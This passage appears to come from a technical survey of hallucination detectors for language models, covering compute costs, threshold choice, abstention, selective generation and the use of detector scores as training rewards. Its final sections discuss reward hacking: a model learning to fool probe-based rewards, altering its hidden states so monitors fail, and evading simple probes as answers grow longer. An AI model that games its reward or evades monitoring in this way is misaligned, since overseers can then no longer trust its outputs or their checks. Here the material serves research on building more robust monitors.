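| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| ICR Probe | 0 | 13.0 |
| Model checks its own answer | 1 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | 5 | 433.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 |

EigenScore's own calculation takes about 8 milliseconds per example, so nearly all of the method's time is spent generating the extra answers. A server can generate them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

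A detector that uses SAE features has to run the SAE's encoder as well as the model. For Google's Gemma-2-9B SAE, encoding one token takes 131,072 × 3,584 multiplications, or about 470 million. The model uses roughly 9 billion per token, so the encoder adds about 5%. A linear probe adds only 3,584 multiplications. If the SAE computes each feature independently, a detector that uses 1,000 features could compute only those, which takes about 3.6 million multiplications. RAGLens could take this shortcut because it worked better with feature values from before the sparse step.

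A detector that needs attention weights forces the model to use slower code, because fast attention code computes each head's output in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. *LEMON* reports that the more accurate version of its detector added 2.6 milliseconds per token on LLaMA-2-13B, or 6% of normal generation time, and that the other version added 8%. The detector's own network took 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds, and extracting the attention weights and updating the network of linked tokens took the rest.

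These timings come from a single RAGTruth example, and longer texts would take longer. LLaMA-2-13B has 1,600 attention heads, so storing all their attention weights for a 4,000-token prompt would take about 51 GB at two bytes per weight. Lookback Lens avoids this because it uses attention weights only for the tokens the model writes.

The most accurate detectors from Obeso and colleagues can also affect the quality of the model's answers, because they make small changes to its weights. Penalizing changes to the output probabilities during training kept this effect small. On Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.890, and GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time.

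### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, and a detector catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers. It flags 40 hallucinated answers and 190 correct ones, so only 17% of its flags are right. Of the 770 answers it doesn't flag, 10 are hallucinated.

A higher threshold on the same detector might catch 50% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 4% of the correct answers. To compare the two thresholds, suppose a missed hallucination does five times as much harm as a false alarm.

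| Hallucinated answers per 1,000 | Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | Missed hallucinations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Low | 230 | 40 | 10 | 240 |
| 50 | High | 63 | 25 | 25 | 163 |
| 200 | Low | 320 | 160 | 40 | 360 |
| 200 | High | 132 | 100 | 100 | 532 |

The high threshold is better when 50 answers are hallucinated, and the low threshold is better when 200 are. The two result in equal harm when just under 10% of answers are hallucinated. With 50 hallucinated answers, the low threshold hardly improves on having no detector, which would result in 250 units of harm.

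Hallucination rates can differ widely between tasks, so one detection threshold is unlikely to suit them all. In RAGTruth, LLaMA-2-7B's hallucination rate was 82% for business descriptions and 34% for summaries.

If the detector outputs a well-calibrated probability, the threshold depends on the relative harms of missed hallucinations and false alarms. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should flag any answer whose probability of being hallucinated is above 1/6, or about 17%. But the probability has to reflect the hallucination rate in actual use. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers outputs 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of answers are hallucinated in use, multiplying those odds by 5/95 gives corrected odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

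False alarms also add up over a long answer. Obeso and colleagues' best detectors caught about 70% of false entities in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. At that rate, an answer with 60 true entities would get six false flags on average. If the flags were independent, about 0.2% of such answers would have no false flags.

### Acting on a high score

A warning is the mildest response because the user still gets the answer. But if only 17% of warnings are correct, users may learn to ignore them. A system could instead send flagged answers to a slower and more reliable checker. In the example with 230 flags, the checker would review 23% of the 1,000 answers, including 40 of the 50 hallucinations.

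Retrieving a document and answering again suits factual hallucinations, and a false alarm adds little more than a search and a second answer. Retrieval is less likely to help if the model already had the right document and failed to use it. Resampling, as in guided decoding with Lookback Lens, can help if the model sometimes gets the answer right, but not if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

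Abstaining has a bigger downside because each false alarm loses a correct answer. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA by stopping the model and substituting a reply such as "I don't know" whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

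### Stopping partway through an answer

Selective generation stops an answer when a hallucination becomes likely and keeps what came before. *LEMON* describes a version in which the detector scores the text so far and the system stops once its confidence drops below a threshold, so the user gets only the text before that point.

Let T be the length an answer would have had without stopping, s the number of tokens the user gets, and h the number of those that are hallucinated. For n answers,

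$$\text{token coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{T_i} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i h_i/T_i}{\sum_i s_i/T_i}$$

Suppose a system writes two 100-token answers, one fully supported and one whose last 40 tokens are hallucinated. If it delivers the first in full and stops the second after 80 tokens, coverage is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. The risk is 0.2 / 1.8, or 11%, compared with 20% without stopping.

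Varying the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under the curve is roughly the average percentage of delivered text that is hallucinated, so lower is better. Averaged over six models and three RAGTruth tasks, the area was 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability. LEMON was again tested only on models it had not trained on. Most of its advantage came from question answering, where the area was 8.1 for LEMON and 14.2 for token probability. The areas were 5.3 and 7.0 on summaries, and 13.3 and 15.6 on business descriptions.

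In the study's plotted example, where LLaMA-2-13B answers questions, LEMON reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43% at 90% token coverage, and 73% of the answers reached the user in full. Some of this benefit may come from shortening answers, since hallucinations can be more common near the end. Comparing LEMON with a rule that cuts every answer at the same fraction of its length would show how much. The measure also fully counts the delivered part of a truncated answer, even if the user needed the ending.

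### Who can use these detectors

Outside users of a closed model can't read its internals, but they can run an open model over its text and apply a detector to the open model's internals. This means processing every answer with a second model.

This worked nearly as well among the open models that Obeso and colleagues tested, but all their detectors did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognize some of a larger model's correct statements. This would seriously limit the detectors' use for checking the strongest closed models.

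### Detector scores as training rewards

A developer can also use a detector's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards outputs that earn high rewards. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) presents this as a third use of internal signals, after detection and steering. However, the model could learn to score well without becoming more accurate, either by writing text that the detector misclassifies or by changing its hidden states so that the detector no longer works correctly.

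In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a mechanistic signal, the reasoning score, as part of the training reward. The score measures how far the logit-lens predictions from several late layers are from the model's final prediction. They interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low score as shallow pattern matching, although very high scores can indicate overthinking. (LUMINA, by contrast, treats a prediction that settles late as a sign of reliance on stored knowledge, and so of hallucination.) Their training method, GRPO-R, rewards correct final answers and adds a smaller reward for each step's reasoning score.

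The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 math problems. Compared with training on final answers alone, GRPO-R raised DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy from 77.0% to 78.8% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.4% on the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of science questions. On the extended GPQA set, which includes that subset, accuracy barely changed (35.9% to 35.7%). The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored between 20% and 28% on GPQA throughout, about the same as guessing among four options. Accuracy fell when the reasoning reward had a larger weight.

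The reward also fits poorly with the detector from the same study. The detector uses a weighted sum of four measures, including the average reasoning score, and no weight can be negative. A higher average can therefore only make an answer look more suspicious, while GRPO-R rewards higher scores up to a limit. For the 7B model, tuning set the average's weight to zero when the detector judged single answers. The accuracy gains don't show whether the reasoning score could still detect errors after training.

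In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B with rewards from probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states. The "features" in the title come from these probes, not from SAEs. One probe finds the entities in a long answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be hallucinated. When the estimate is high, the model chooses in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward.

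The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, though it could still write text that misleads the probes. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same responses with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

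The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less on its own and 13 from resolving flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model with the same detector and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit didn't require training. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer.

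The probes still worked after training. With corrections inserted, 85% of the detector's flags were right, and it caught 56% of the hallucinations. There are no matching figures from before training, so its performance may have dropped somewhat. Training also never rewarded the model for avoiding this detector.

The test was harder for the reward probes because the model had been trained to score well on them. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, the shares of successful corrections and retractions were about the same whether the probes were applied to the original model's hidden states or the trained model's. The comparison used a single training run. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final judgments, so the probes and the evaluation may share its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training could still teach a model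 to evade the probes.

Studies of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, give mixed evidence on this risk. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a linear probe used in the reward still flagged nearly all bad responses after training, with few false alarms. But the test used the same set of responses before and after training, so it couldn't reveal new kinds of cheating that the probe would miss.

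*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged the hidden states or used only the last one, were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and its score was much less sensitive to length.
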